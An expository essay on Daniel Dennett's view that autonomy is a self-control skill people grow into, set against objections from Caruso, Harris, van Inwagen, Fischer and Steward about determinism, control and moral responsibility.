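# Dennett on growing into autonomy, and whether responding to reasons is enough for free action

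## The question: can a person be responsible for acts that began in what no one chose?

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) held that free will is a skill of self-control. Infants lack it, normal adults have it, and each person acquires it gradually, through a process that begins entirely outside that person's control. He concluded that adults are responsible for what they do, even though nobody is responsible for having acquired the skill. Other philosophers have disputed his account of self-control, his conclusion about responsibility, or both. Their disagreement is part of a much older debate about whether people can act freely if everything they do has causes that began before they were born.

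Even a broken promise raises this question. Suppose a man promises his sister on Monday to fetch their father from hospital on Friday, and she agrees to work that day because she trusts him. On Friday he stays at home. Nothing prevented him from going; he just didn't feel like driving. His sister blames him, and most people would agree with her. But he let her down because he puts his own ease before other people's plans, as he has since he was a boy. His parents never made him finish anything, and he was born restless and easily bored. He chose neither his parents nor his temperament, and the causes of what he did on Friday were at work before he existed.

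Set out as an argument, the puzzle runs like this:

1. No one controls how he or she begins: the genes, the parents, the time and place of birth, the first years of upbringing.
2. What a person later becomes and does comes from those beginnings, together with whatever else happens to that person along the way.
3. A person is responsible for an act only if he or she controlled what the act came from.
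4. So no one is responsible for anything.

People who state the puzzle quickly tend to go straight from an act's unchosen beginning to the conclusion that the person is not responsible for it. They leave out the premise that people are responsible only for acts whose origins they controlled. Without a principle like this, facts about where acts come from do not settle who is responsible for them, and much of the philosophy is about whether the principle is true.

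One reply is that the brother helped form his own character. Aristotle argued similarly that people become virtuous or vicious through the choices they repeat, so a bad character is partly the work of the person who has it. The brother could have started keeping small promises at twenty. But those earlier choices also came from a character, so Aristotle's answer seems only to move the question back, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002). Few people stop blaming one another when they hear this objection. Strawson (2011), in *Free will*, thinks the argument against responsibility is very strong when suitably developed, but also that in many people the experience of choosing produces a conviction of absolute responsibility that no argument weakens. If Strawson is right, the puzzle lasts because people can neither refute the argument nor give up the conviction.

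### The terms of the dispute

*Determinism* is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If it is true, any world that exactly matched this one on Monday and had the same laws would contain the same broken promise on Friday. Physicists have not settled whether determinism is true, since some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic and others are not. The puzzle about beginnings arises either way, because if pure chance had shaped part of the brother's temperament, he would have controlled that part no more than the rest.

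*Compatibilism* is the view that people can act freely and responsibly even if determinism is true. In Thomas Hobbes's early, simple version, a person is free if he does what he wants and meets no obstacle. The brother wanted to stay at home and nobody forced him to, so by this standard he stayed freely. This standard is too generous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) objects that someone in the grip of hallucinations may also do what she wants without obstruction, and hardly anyone would say that she acts of her own free will. Later compatibilists therefore require more, and many require *reasons-responsiveness*, the capacity to recognise reasons for and against an act and to adjust what one does to them. The brother presumably had this capacity, since he knew that his sister was counting on him, and a reminder that their father was waiting alone might have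 got him into the car.

*Incompatibilism* denies that freedom can survive determinism. Peter van Inwagen's short argument for it, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, is that if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither the laws nor what happened before our birth is up to us, so their consequences, including what we do today, are not up to us either. On another incompatibilist argument, closer to the puzzle about beginnings, a free agent must be the *ultimate* source of the act, which means that something necessary for the act originates in the agent and had no sufficient conditions anywhere else. Under determinism, the sufficient conditions for the brother's staying at home were in place before he was born. Compatibilists have seldom disputed that determinism rules out ultimate sources,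 and have more often denied that freedom requires one.

Some incompatibilists, called *libertarians* (the word has nothing to do with politics here), hold that determinism is false and that people sometimes act freely. Thomas Reid, writing in 1788, thought a man free in an action if he himself, and no other being, caused the determination of his will. A libertarian can say that the brother could still have picked up the car keys, even with everything up to Friday morning exactly as it was.

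*Free-will sceptics* hold that nobody has free will, or at least that there is not enough reason to believe that anyone does. Older sceptics, such as Baron d'Holbach in 1770, based their case on determinism, but most recent ones do not. Derk Pereboom, a leading sceptic, argues that the kind of indeterminism libertarians usually propose would not help, because it leaves the agent unable to settle which decision occurs. If a random event in the brother's brain had tipped him towards the car, his going would have been lucky for his father, and it is hard to see why the brother should get the credit.

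All these parties are arguing about *moral responsibility*, which differs from merely causing something. A person who flips a switch with no reason to expect an explosion has caused the explosion, but may well not be to blame for it. Calling someone morally responsible for an act means that the act arose in the right way from powers that qualify a person for praise and blame. Very young children can break a vase, but they do not yet have those powers.

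The sceptics' target, *basic desert*, is narrower still. By Pereboom's definition, which Caruso repeats in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), agents have basic desert when they deserve blame or praise just because they performed an act and understood its moral status. It doesn't depend on the good effects of blaming or on any agreement people may have made. In a thought experiment that goes back to Immanuel Kant, a man murders everyone else on a remote island. He can never leave, nobody will ever come, and he is too full of hatred to reform. Punishing him would protect no one and improve nothing. Anyone who still feels that he deserves to suffer for what he did is thinking of basic desert.

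A sceptic who rejects basic desert can still keep much of the practice of holding people responsible. The sister may still ask her brother why he stayed at home, tell him his answer is poor and expect an apology. In *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, Caruso and Pereboom defend the parts of this practice that aim at reconciliation or the wrongdoer's moral formation, but reject some that are purely backward-looking.

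### Dennett, Caruso and the phrase about growing

Dennett taught philosophy at Tufts University and wrote about free will for some forty years. In *Elbow Room: The Varieties of Free Will Worth Wanting* (1984), he asked which kinds of freedom people have reason to care about, and argued that human beings can have those kinds while being entirely physical organisms. He did not think people have reason to want a freedom that would require them to make themselves from nothing. Bruce Waller, a sceptic about moral responsibility, quotes Dennett in *Against Moral Responsibility* (2011) as tracing scepticism about culpability to "a misplaced reverence for an absolutist ideal". Waller agrees with Dennett that no one has miraculous powers of self-making, but holds that moral responsibility would require them. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), Dennett added that the capacity for self-control developed in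 the human species through natural and cultural evolution before it could develop in any particular child.

Gregg Caruso, a professor of philosophy at SUNY Corning, is among the best-known living sceptics. He holds that what people do and the way they are ultimately result from factors beyond their control, so nobody ever has basic desert. He and Dennett met at a conference in Beirut in May 2018, and the magazine *Aeon* published their debate, "Just Deserts", on 4 October that year. In 2021 they expanded it into a book of three exchanges.

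In the first exchange of Dennett and Caruso's *Just Deserts*, Caruso granted that normal adults respond to reasons, but pointed out that the particular reasons that move them, along with their likes, dislikes and psychological dispositions, are ultimately the result of factors beyond their control. Dennett replied, "So what?" He said Caruso was missing that "autonomy is something one grows into". The process is "initially entirely beyond one's control", he said, but as people mature and learn, they become able to control more and more of their activities and choices, and in time their thoughts and attitudes as well. Dennett used *autonomy* to mean an agent's control of itself, which comes in degrees and which no other agent exercises on its behalf.

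Dennett's idea dates from the 2018 *Aeon* text, which was edited and expanded for the first exchange in the book. Gonzaga University's *DEC 3*, a set of lecture notes on the magazine version, summarises his reply as "So what? We grow into our autonomy." In a long extract that the biologist Jerry Coyne posted on the day of publication, in Why Evolution Is True's *Free will and moral responsibility* (2018), Dennett tells the reader "You weren't responsible for becoming an autonomous agent". He adds that, since the reader is one, other people may properly hold him or her responsible in all but the most dire circumstances. Dennett also thought that autonomous people have a duty to look after their autonomy, so it is fair to blame someone for getting drunk or being duped.

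With "So what?", Dennett accepts that nobody controls how they begin, but rejects the demand for control over everything an act came from. His reason is that some people can govern themselves and others, such as babies and the severely mentally ill, cannot. Anyone can observe this difference, and we use it to decide whom to excuse. Dennett thinks that insisting on some further condition before an adult is "truly deserving" ignores it. His argument falls short of a refutation, because Caruso accepts the same difference and calls it undeniable, but says that control and responsiveness to reasons are "not enough" for basic desert.

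Caruso also objects to the growing itself, and he restates this objection in the second exchange. People build up their skills and competence through a series of actions, and Caruso argues that each action comes from *constitutive luck* (luck in the character, talents and upbringing that make a person who he or she is), from luck in the circumstances around the time of acting, or from both. "I do not see how we can undo luck with more luck", he writes in Dennett and Caruso, citing the philosopher Neil Levy. The brother might have trained himself at twenty to keep his word, but he did not arrange his readiness to try or the presence of anyone who would have pushed him to. Dennett agrees that luck does not undo luck, but answers that work and skill do.

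### Two claims that can come apart

Dennett's reply combines two claims. The first is that a newborn who controls almost nothing can grow into an adult who controls a great deal, without the child having made itself at any point. The second is that responding to reasons is enough for free action, so once an adult can recognise reasons and adjust to them, his acts are free and he can be held responsible for them, whatever produced that ability.

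Someone can accept either claim and reject the other. Caruso does not dispute that people have control in various degrees, so even a complete and accurate history of how children acquire it would not persuade him. And if responding to reasons is enough for free action, it does not follow that the capacity must develop slowly, since an adult who somehow came into existence fully competent would have it too. A boy gains control over his conduct between the ages of two and twenty, but it takes a further argument to show that he becomes blameworthy at the same rate.

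The strength of the claim about reasons depends on what "free" means. Pereboom, who wrote the foreword to *Just Deserts*, describes the free will that Dennett thinks worth wanting as a capacity for rational response, and observes that few philosophers think this capacity is incompatible with determinism. Caruso defines free will as whatever control basic desert requires. An adult who responds to reasons is almost trivially free on Dennett's definition, but whether that adult is free on Caruso's is the point in dispute. The disagreement is therefore partly about words, and Pereboom suspects that the two are close in substance on the basics. Maarten Boudry, reviewing the book, goes further and finds Dennett sceptical about all the same things as Caruso, except that Dennett thinks they were never worth denying.

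But Dennett wanted free will to be more than a psychological capacity. In a joint interview with Caruso, Tufts Now's *Do We Deserve Our Punishments—and Our Rewards?* (2021), he called free will uninteresting if it has nothing to do with moral responsibility. In the book, he argued that someone who makes a promise on Monday and breaks it on Friday deserves blame for what he did, and that if this is not basic desert, "so much the worse for basic desert". So the claim about reasons must at least support the conclusion that the brother, who could see why he should go to the hospital and could have acted on that reason, deserves his sister's reproach, and that her reproach is more than a useful way of getting him to go next time.

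Much of the case against holding a person responsible for such acts rests on using the word "control" as though lacking control over one's beginnings were the same as being controlled by them. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, argues that they are not the same, because causation and control are different things.

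## What Dennett means by control

Once a bullet has left the gun, nobody controls it. The explosion, gravity and the wind cause its whole path, but no mechanism compares that path with the one the shooter intended or corrects it. A guided missile obeys the same physical laws, but its sensors register its position, its computer works out how far it has drifted off course, and its fins turn it back towards the target. In his 2019 lecture, Dennett illustrates the difference between causation and control with ballistic trajectories like the bullet's and with remote control.

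In *Elbow Room* he had defined control roughly like this: A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants B to be in. To do that, A needs a goal, feedback about what B is doing, and some means of adjusting B when B goes off course. In a simple machine, the goal may be just a setting, like the temperature on a thermostat. The remote past meets none of these conditions. The state of the world a century before the brother was born helped to cause his staying at home on Friday, but it had no goal for him, no feedback about what he was doing, and no means of stopping him if he had set off for the hospital. His sister, ringing him that morning to nag him, would have come closer to controlling him than the past did.

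A pilot who steers a drone by radio from the ground controls it. If engineers move the steering into an onboard computer and switch off the radio link, the drone controls itself, although its movements have as many causes as before. Dennett (2017), in *Response to De Caro, Lavazza, Lemos, and Pereboom*, invites readers to think of themselves as drones with onboard control, and in that sense autonomous. His comparison concerns only who does the steering. It does not address where the goals came from, and a sceptic may say that our genes and parents chose ours much as a drone's makers chose its goals. Dennett points out that the engineers and mathematicians who study control can easily tell systems that control themselves from systems that other agents control, and that determinism does not threaten their discipline. If anything, determinism makes control easier, because random disturbances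 tend to interfere with it.

Engineers also count a machine's *degrees of freedom*, the independent ways in which it can move or change. A door on its hinges has one, since it can only swing, and a robot arm may have five. A controller has to manage each of them, which is why Dennett, in Tufts Now's *Our Brains, Our Selves* (2020), calls a degree of freedom "an opportunity for control". He thinks human beings have millions, because people can choose what to think about as well as where to put their hands and feet. On Friday morning the brother could turn his mind to the sofa, the traffic, his father waiting in a hospital chair or what his sister would say that evening. Having these options doesn't amount to controlling them, any more than a rag doll controls its floppy limbs. Dennett thinks opposed processes in the brain compete and the winner steers for a while, with no central controller,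 although there seems to be one.

If there is no captain, it can seem that the brain chooses and the person merely finds out. The American writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris argues this in *Free Will* (2012), which calls free will an illusion. He writes that when he chose coffee over tea, events in his brain made the choice for him, and he could neither inspect nor influence them. Dennett replies in *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"* (2017) that Harris can influence those events, just not at the moment they take effect. A tennis player cannot reconsider her return once the serve is on its way, but she still has indirect control over her strokes. Similarly, an earlier choice can change the settings in the brain that determine a later one.

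Some methods of self-control are cruder. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so he could listen to the Sirens without giving in. Dennett describes a factory worker who handcuffs herself to safety levers that jerk her hands clear of a punch press. She no longer has to think about keeping her hands safe, because she decided weeks ago to use the handcuffs. The brother, knowing how lazy he was, could have asked a friend on Thursday to come and get him out of the house. Children have to learn such methods, and some adults never use them well.

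### No controller controls everything

The philosopher John Lemos doubts that this kind of control is enough for responsibility. In an example he borrows from Waller, Ann and Barbara face the same choice. Both have the abilities Dennett requires of a responsible person, but Barbara chooses better. If determinism is true, Lemos argues, conditions beyond Ann's control made her the way she is and explain why she could not have chosen as Barbara did. Dennett agrees that there are such conditions, but says this "has no bite". No controller can control everything, so no controller can control all of its own controls. A drone's steering computer did not choose its own circuits, and a second computer added to choose them would not have chosen its own circuits either.

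He then argues by *reductio ad absurdum* that a thing can control an outcome without controlling everything its control depends on. Every controller depends on parts, a design and a starting state that it did not control. If control required controlling these too, no driver would ever have controlled a car, which is absurd. Making some of the events inside the controller undetermined would not meet this requirement, because the controller would not control those events either.

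This succeeds as an argument about control. A driver who has control of her car differs from one who has lost it in a skid, whether or not she chose her own reflexes. But someone can accept that this control is real and still deny, as Caruso does, that it is the kind basic desert requires. Pereboom (2017) takes the same position in *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism*, while agreeing that determined agents could shape, control and cause their actions in robust ways.

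Dennett answers that an indeterministic universe could not supply that control either, so people lose nothing by doing without it. A sceptic can conclude instead that if no universe could supply it, nobody deserves blame in the basic sense. Which conclusion is right depends on whether a standard that nobody could meet is reasonable, and facts about controllers will not settle that question.

### "Could have done otherwise"

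Blaming the brother seems to assume that he could have gone to the hospital. Yet if determinism is true, the state of the world on Friday morning guaranteed that he would stay at home. Dennett approaches this problem through what he considers a mistake by the British philosopher J. L. Austin. Austin imagined missing a very short putt and insisted that he could have holed it with conditions "as they precisely were". He added that further experiments might confirm his belief.

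Dennett objects that no further experiment could reproduce those conditions. If Austin lined up ten similar putts and sank nine, the sun would be a little lower each time, the green drier or damper, and Austin more tired or more relaxed. That variation makes the nine successes good evidence that he could have holed the putt he missed, since an ability has to hold up when circumstances change a little. Under determinism, replaying the same putt exactly would always produce the same miss, and we would learn nothing about Austin's golf. Similarly, a car travelling at 60 miles an hour can do 80, though only if the driver presses harder on the accelerator. Nobody denies this just because the car cannot do 80 with the pedal exactly where it is, since by that standard it could not do 40 either.

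In *Freedom Evolves*, Dennett imagines two chess programs that play each other over and over on one computer. The computer is deterministic, so if every game started from the same state, the programs would play the same game every time, and the result would not show which was better. If they instead draw on a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic procedure that yields numbers with no obvious pattern, the games differ. After enough games, a programmer can say which program is stronger and why. The programmer can also sensibly answer whether the losing program could have castled in a game where it did not. The answer is yes if slightly different numbers would have led it to castle, and no if a program with its design would never make that move in positions of that kind.

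In his reply to Lemos, Dennett considers the extreme case of this comparison, a single program playing against itself. He suggests that Ann and Barbara might be just as alike until the equivalent of a coin flip in the brain led them to choose differently. Ann's choice turned out worse, but no repair could make her brain more like Barbara's, and the better choice was as accessible to her as to Barbara. So to find out whether the brother could have gone to the hospital, one would ask whether he has kept similar promises, and whether he would have gone if he had been reminded or had slept better.

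Incompatibilists reply that this is a real ability but the wrong one. Reviewing *Elbow Room* in 1988, Peter van Inwagen found considerable merits in it but complained that Dennett had told readers nothing about whether people can be accountable for acts that follow logically from the laws of nature and the remote past. Van Inwagen's own argument that such acts are not up to us is known as the Consequence Argument. *When the Will is Free* sets it out in logical notation, which can be put roughly into words as follows. Let P₀ be a complete description of the world at some instant before there were human beings, L the laws of nature, and P any truth, such as that the brother stays at home on Friday. "N" before a statement means that it is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about it.

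1. If determinism is true, then necessarily, if P₀ and L are both true, P is true.
2. So necessarily, if P₀ is true, then if L is true, P is true.
3. Nobody has a choice about what is necessary, so N(if P₀, then if L, then P).
4. Nobody has a choice about the remote past: N(P₀).
5. So N(if L, then P).
6. Nobody has a choice about the laws of nature: N(L).
7. So N(P). Nobody has a choice about whether the brother stays at home.

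Steps 5 and 7 depend on a rule that van Inwagen calls Beta: if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about the fact that if p is true, q is true, then nobody has a choice about q. Defenders of the argument think no one could reasonably reject the other steps, so they think its soundness depends on Beta.

Dennett thinks the whole discussion of this argument depends on Austin's mistake, because it assumes that having a choice means being able to act differently with the past exactly as it was. If having a choice is instead an ability like Austin's skill at putting, then the brother had a choice about Friday, even though he had none about the remote past or the laws. Beta then fails, because a person can be unable to affect the past or the laws and still be able to do something other than what follows from them.

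John Martin Fischer, a philosopher who reviewed *Freedom Evolves*, thinks Dennett dismisses the stricter question too quickly. Dennett had argued in the book that serious investigators of what is possible never ask whether the same event would recur in exactly the same circumstances. Fischer (2003) replies that investigators don't know every detail of the past, so it makes sense for them to ask what the laws of nature allow more generally. People thinking about their own freedom, he says, picture several paths leading on from the one past that actually happened. A benefit on one of those paths gives a person a reason to act only if she can "get there from here". On Dennett's test, every path on which the brother drives to the hospital starts from a slightly different past, so it is not clear that he could have got there from where he was.

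Fischer agrees with Dennett that people can be responsible for what they do even if determinism is true, but he thinks determinism would still deprive them of a freedom that matters. Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, still ties responsibility more closely to freedom, holding that people are responsible for what they have done only if they were able to act otherwise on some occasion.

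Another of Dennett's arguments against the fear of determinism uses the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by a single rule about how many of their neighbours are on. The starting pattern fixes everything that follows, yet people have designed patterns that deflect or swallow others that would have destroyed them. Dennett concludes that a deterministic world can contain things that avoid harms. Whatever they avoid must have been avoidable, so not everything in such a world is inevitable.

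Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, answers that incompatibilists call only what actually happens inevitable, not the harms people avoid. If a player dodges a baseball, the blow was not inevitable, since it never came, but the dodge may have been. She says that people who worry about determinism want to know what they could have done in the situation they were actually in, and that Dennett needs to explain why it should help to know what they could have done in a slightly different one.

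Steward also offers a better reading of "could have". A driver who says she could have turned left at a junction is thinking of the real junction, where no sign forbade the turn and nobody held a gun to her head, rather than a range of similar junctions. Likewise, Austin was claiming an ability he had on that green at that moment, as a good golfer on form with a short putt to make. Further putts would be evidence of that ability, not what it consists in. This reading helps Dennett because it makes the brother's capacity to keep his word a fact about Friday itself. However, having a general ability on Friday may not be enough to make him able to use it then.

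### The puppet who loves his strings

In *Free Will*, Harris summed up compatibilism as the claim that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings. Dennett's review of the book, which circulated by early 2014 and appeared in a journal in 2017, objects that a puppet is controlled by a puppeteer. When sunlight bouncing off a ripe apple leads someone to pick it, Dennett writes, no "Captain Worldaroundme" is controlling that person. In his view, people use information from the world to control themselves.

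Dennett distinguishes other agents from the rest of our environment, using a contrast from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, only has to work out the best use of what he finds there. Once a second person arrives, he also has to think about what that person intends and what to keep secret. In *The Marionette's Lament*, Harris (2014) replies that he never equated ordinary causes with a human puppeteer who overrides what people want, and meant only that chance and necessity move each of us. Dennett's objection therefore works against the puppet image on the cover of Harris's book, but doesn't affect Harris's argument about causes.

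By 2019 Dennett had accepted Harris's jibe about puppets who love their strings. In the Amherst lecture he says Harris is right, because loving your strings involves protecting them from people who would turn you into a puppet. On this view, the strings are the desires, beliefs and habits by which a person moves himself, and protecting them requires keeping his thoughts private. Someone who could read the brother's mind would know which excuse he was about to believe and could offer it at the right moment, much as a card player who can see an opponent's hand knows when to bluff.

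Dennett thinks that many people have inflated this sensible wish for privacy into a wish to be absolutely unpredictable, which would require indeterminism. A person needs to be unpredictable only to those who might exploit him. Dennett compares this with a lottery, which is fair whether the organisers draw the winning ticket before or after they sell the tickets, as long as nobody can find out the result in advance. The one exception he allows is that he would want indeterminism to be true if he had to play rock, paper, scissors for high stakes against an all-knowing god.

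### Has Dennett changed the subject?

Harris's more serious charge is that Dennett is no longer talking about free will. In *Free Will and "Free Will"*, Harris (2012) agrees with Dennett that the libertarian idea makes no sense, that indeterminism would not make anyone freer, and that effort and planning change what people can do. But he thinks Dennett replaces the traditional idea with a revised one. According to Harris, Dennett treats free will like colour. Physics shows that objects are not coloured in quite the way they seem, yet we are not wrong to call apples red. Harris prefers a comparison with the impression of seeing a whole room sharply at once. Only a small area at the centre of vision is sharp, and people can notice this if they pay close attention. A philosopher could redefine "continuous vision" to fit the facts, but Harris thinks it would be better to admit that the impression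 was wrong.

Harris later made the same point with an analogy to Atlantis. He imagines that nearly everyone believes in the lost kingdom, and some philosophers announce that it exists and is Sicily. Sicily is real and well worth studying, but it never sank beneath the sea, which is much of what drew people to Atlantis. Harris thinks that redefining free will in a similar way leaves out the feeling that one could have acted differently in that very moment, and with it the belief that evildoers are the ultimate cause of their evil and that it is rational to hate them.

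Dennett replies that correcting an idea is a normal part of inquiry. When people learned that the sun does not go round the earth, they did not conclude that there was no sun. Psychologists who study memory and attention also use cleaned-up versions of everyday concepts, and nobody accuses them of changing the subject. He also doubts that most people hold the idea Harris attacks, and cites a 2005 survey by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues in which between 60 and 80% of participants agreed with statements that fit compatibilism. Harris is unimpressed by the survey because Nahmias and his colleagues worried that participants had not understood what determinism implies. He also answers that, in Dennett's analogy, free will corresponds to the belief that the sun circles the earth, which people did have to give up.

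Neither Dennett nor Harris can settle this by ordinary usage alone, because ordinary people may well hold both ideas at once. Dennett's best reply concerns what the concept of free will is for. Harris still wants to treat people who can respond to warnings and demands differently from people who cannot, and Dennett points out that ordinary people often mean this same difference when they say that someone lacks free will. But Harris would hold people responsible only so far as it does some good. He would blame Austin for not trying hard enough at the putt only to urge him to try harder next time. Dennett wants blame to be justified by what the person was able to do, and the word "free" matters to him because he thinks that ability is real. He compares it to speaking and reading, which people learn with a great deal of help from society.

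## How a child becomes a self-controlling adult

A two-year-old may turn the pages of a picture book and recite a story she has heard many times. She can't read yet, but her parents behave as though she can, running a finger under the words and asking her what happens next. At six she reads aloud while someone corrects her. By ten she reads alone and learns things from books that nobody at home could have told her. Hardly any child learns to read without a teacher, but once she grows up she reads for herself.

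Dennett rejects the idea that free will is a "magical metaphysical endowment" and compares it with learning to speak, read and write. The comparison helps explain how someone could acquire an ability gradually, neither creating it alone nor receiving it complete from others. It does not show that having the ability justifies blame, just as a reading test can establish that a man was able to read a warning sign but not what he deserves for ignoring it.

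Dennett described the stages of this growth in several works over more than forty years. *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), an early essay, is the most systematic. It lists six conditions that a morally responsible person must meet. Dennett orders them by which condition depends on which, not by when children meet them, but children seem to meet them in roughly the same order.

### From wants to reasons

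When a baby cries, her father supposes that she wants milk, and when he brings the bottle she stops. He has explained and predicted her behaviour by attributing a desire to her. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*, and he calls anything whose behaviour people can usefully predict this way an *intentional system*. Dogs and chess computers meet this very low standard, and so does a potted ivy that grows round a corner "seeking" the light. Dennett had heard loggers in Maine say of a young spruce that "he wants to spread his limbs". So the baby has wants in this sense from the beginning, but she cannot state a reason for anything she does.

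The next condition is reciprocity, which requires having beliefs and desires about the beliefs and desires of others. Dennett discusses a dog that wanted the chair its owner was sitting in. After whimpering without success, it scratched at the front door, and when the owner got up to let it out, it ran back and took the chair. Although the dog seems to have wanted its owner to believe something false, Dennett points out that it may simply have learned that scratching brings the owner to the door. Similarly, a baby who has learned that crying brings her father may understand no more about his mind than most people do about the inside of a vending machine.

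Speech requires more, according to a theory Dennett takes from the philosopher Paul Grice. A speaker who means something intends the listener to respond in a certain way, partly because the listener recognises that intention. Dennett imagines leaving out the china his daughter has broken so that his wife will find it. He wants her to draw a conclusion, but he has not told her anything, because his plan works even if she never suspects it. A child who holds up a broken cup and says "I did it" wants her mother to understand that she is owning up. Few speakers have thought about Grice's conditions, and Dennett concludes that people can have such complicated intentions without being aware of them.

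Adults draw children into this practice well before the children can manage it alone. In *On Failures of Freedom and the Fear of Science*, a short essay in *Dædalus*, Dennett (2003) asked how an infant without morals or freedom becomes a moral agent. He calls a human self "the largely unwitting creation of an interpersonal design process", in which adults encourage small children to communicate and, in particular, to ask for reasons and give them. The theologian Schubert Ogden copied the essay's main passages into his notebook, in *What is it to be rational?*.

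For example, a mother asks her three-year-old why he hit his friend. He has no answer, so she asks whether it was because the friend took his truck. She then replies to the reason she has supplied, explaining that the friend had asked first. After many such conversations, the boy begins to offer reasons himself, and he finds that his mother accepts "he took it" more readily than "I wanted to". He also learns that he can ask his mother for her reasons.

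Dennett connects this practice with responsibility by drawing on the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A person is responsible for an action under some description only if she was aware of it under that description, since otherwise she could not say what she was doing or why. A girl who gives the dog chocolate knows that she is feeding it, but may have no idea that she is poisoning it. Her parents can ask why she fed the dog, but not why she poisoned it. Only someone who can take part in giving reasons can be argued into or out of an action, and Dennett holds that people are not responsible in matters where they are incapable of "listening to reason".

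The *Dædalus* essay describes two thresholds on the way to adulthood. A child crosses the first if its carers succeed in "kindling a communicator". Some children never do, which Dennett says is bad luck and not their fault. The second is the threshold of moral responsibility. Children who cross the first still differ widely in their talents for thinking, talking and self-control, because of their genes, their surroundings and chance. But Dennett thinks that most of these differences hardly affect whether a child crosses the second. Few people could become a Bach, he writes, but almost everybody can learn to read and write well enough to be an informed citizen. His claim about the second threshold is empirical, and it is least secure for children whose early years were very bad.

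### Learning to question oneself

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word *wanton* for a creature that has desires but does not care which of them moves it to act. He thought all nonhuman animals and small children were wantons, and in 1976 Dennett could think of no plausible counterexample. A four-year-old may want a biscuit and also want to please her grandmother, who has told her to wait, but on Frankfurt's view she does not care which desire she acts on. An adult on a diet can want cake and also want not to be moved by that desire. Frankfurt called this second desire a *second-order volition*, and he thought having such volitions was essential to being a person.

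Frankfurt's distinction does not explain how anyone gets from the first condition to the second. Dennett suggests that people do it by treating themselves as they have learned to treat others: "one schools oneself, one offers oneself persuasions, arguments, threats, bribes". The boy whose mother used to ask why he hit his friend begins to ask himself the same question. This takes no mental power beyond the practice of giving reasons, which he now applies to himself. Changing a desire by taking a pill would not count, because the person would not be appealing to his own reason.

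According to Dennett, conscious thought becomes necessary only at this stage. A bird can feign a broken wing to lure a fox away from the bird's nest without thinking about what the fox believes, and people can speak without thinking about the intentions Grice attributes to speakers. But people cannot argue themselves out of a desire unless they know what they want and why.

Dennett's later theory of the mind seems to threaten this step. If the brain has no central controller, as he came to hold, the voice in which people question themselves might be only a commentary on decisions that other processes have already made. Ismael (2006), in *Saving the Baby*, reads Dennett as holding that the brain gathers information into a running story about the self, and even produces reasons for acting, but that the story has no effect on what the body does. If that is right, the boy's question to himself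 cannot help him keep his temper.

Ismael agrees that there is no little captain in the head, but argues that the story can still steer. She describes a ship whose computer uses instrument readings to plot the ship's position on a map, compares it with the destination and works out a new heading, which a crew of automatons carries out. The map guides the ship even though nobody on board needs to understand the whole voyage, and it lets the ship use everything stored there when its situation changes. A termite colony, by contrast, has no map anywhere, and each insect does its own task.

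Ismael's ship is a better model of growing up than the termite colony, because an older child can use what she knows about herself. A girl who knows she gets spiteful when tired can go to bed before she starts an argument. Dennett's own remarks were close to this view by 2020, at least, when he told Tufts Now that consciousness is for control and that many of its features "get installed culturally and at mother's knee", along with language.

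### How one choice changes a later one

Someone who can think about his own desires can also predict them. In a 2003 interview with Publishers Weekly, Dennett called the human ability to think beyond the immediate situation "both our blessing and our curse", because it lets people plan for a distant future but also presents them with moral dilemmas. The same ability lets a person see that his will is probably going to be weak next Friday and prepare for it now.

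Another version of the brother who left his father at the hospital might have the same parents and the same restless temperament. At twenty he promises to help a friend move house and then stays in bed. She tells him she has stopped asking him for anything. He is hurt, and he works out that he says yes because he likes to please people, but the pleasure has worn off by the time the day comes. So he decides never to agree to anything on the spot. For some months he has to remind himself of this rule, and he often forgets. By twenty-one he pauses without a reminder. He makes fewer promises and is more likely to keep the ones he makes.

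At twenty-three he notices that he still backs out of anything that starts early. He begins offering to pick someone up on the way, so that staying in bed would leave that person waiting on a street corner. By twenty-six his friends rely on him, and he has come to enjoy that. At thirty he promises his sister to fetch their father. On Friday morning he doesn't feel like driving, but he takes the keys without debating it.

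When the brother reaches for the keys, he can't inspect or change whatever in his brain makes him do it, but he has been changing it for ten years. Dennett told Harris that an earlier choice can change the settings that determine a later one, which can in turn influence a third, and said he was using the word "determine" deliberately. Changing himself this way depends on earlier choices reliably causing later ones. If the brother's resolution at twenty had made no difference to what he did at twenty-one, he would have had no way to improve.

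Dennett argues that an act done from habit need not be less free than one that follows deliberation. When he receives something, he says "thank you" out of habit, unaware of what causes it in his brain, but he would override the habit if he had a reason to. Similarly, the brother would have put the keys down if the hospital had rung to say that their father was staying another night.

Harris accepts that people can prepare for their own weakness, as when someone clears the house of sweets so that he is unlikely to eat dessert that evening. But Harris objects that this person cannot know why he was able to do it today and not yesterday. Dennett answers that the person may know exactly which train of thought led him to it, just as the brother knows that his friend's remark moved him. Harris could then ask why the remark moved the brother at twenty when a similar one at eighteen had not. Dennett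 thinks people can often answer that question too. They will run out of answers if someone keeps asking, but Dennett says they can still be "partially, largely responsible". This may not be enough to stop the regress.

The brother needed some luck to begin, as Caruso would point out, and the method does not always work, but Dennett relies on it working often enough. He writes that he hates grading essays but does it when the grades are due, and that if he almost never managed such things, he would begin to doubt his own free will.

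### Why adults hold children responsible early

Children need practice at keeping promises, so parents hold them to promises before they can keep them reliably. They hold a five-year-old to her promise to feed the rabbit, remind her twice, and are disappointed when she forgets. They treat her as slightly more responsible than she is, much as they once treated her as if she could read. She learns that other people's plans can depend on what she says, and she begins to want them to trust her.

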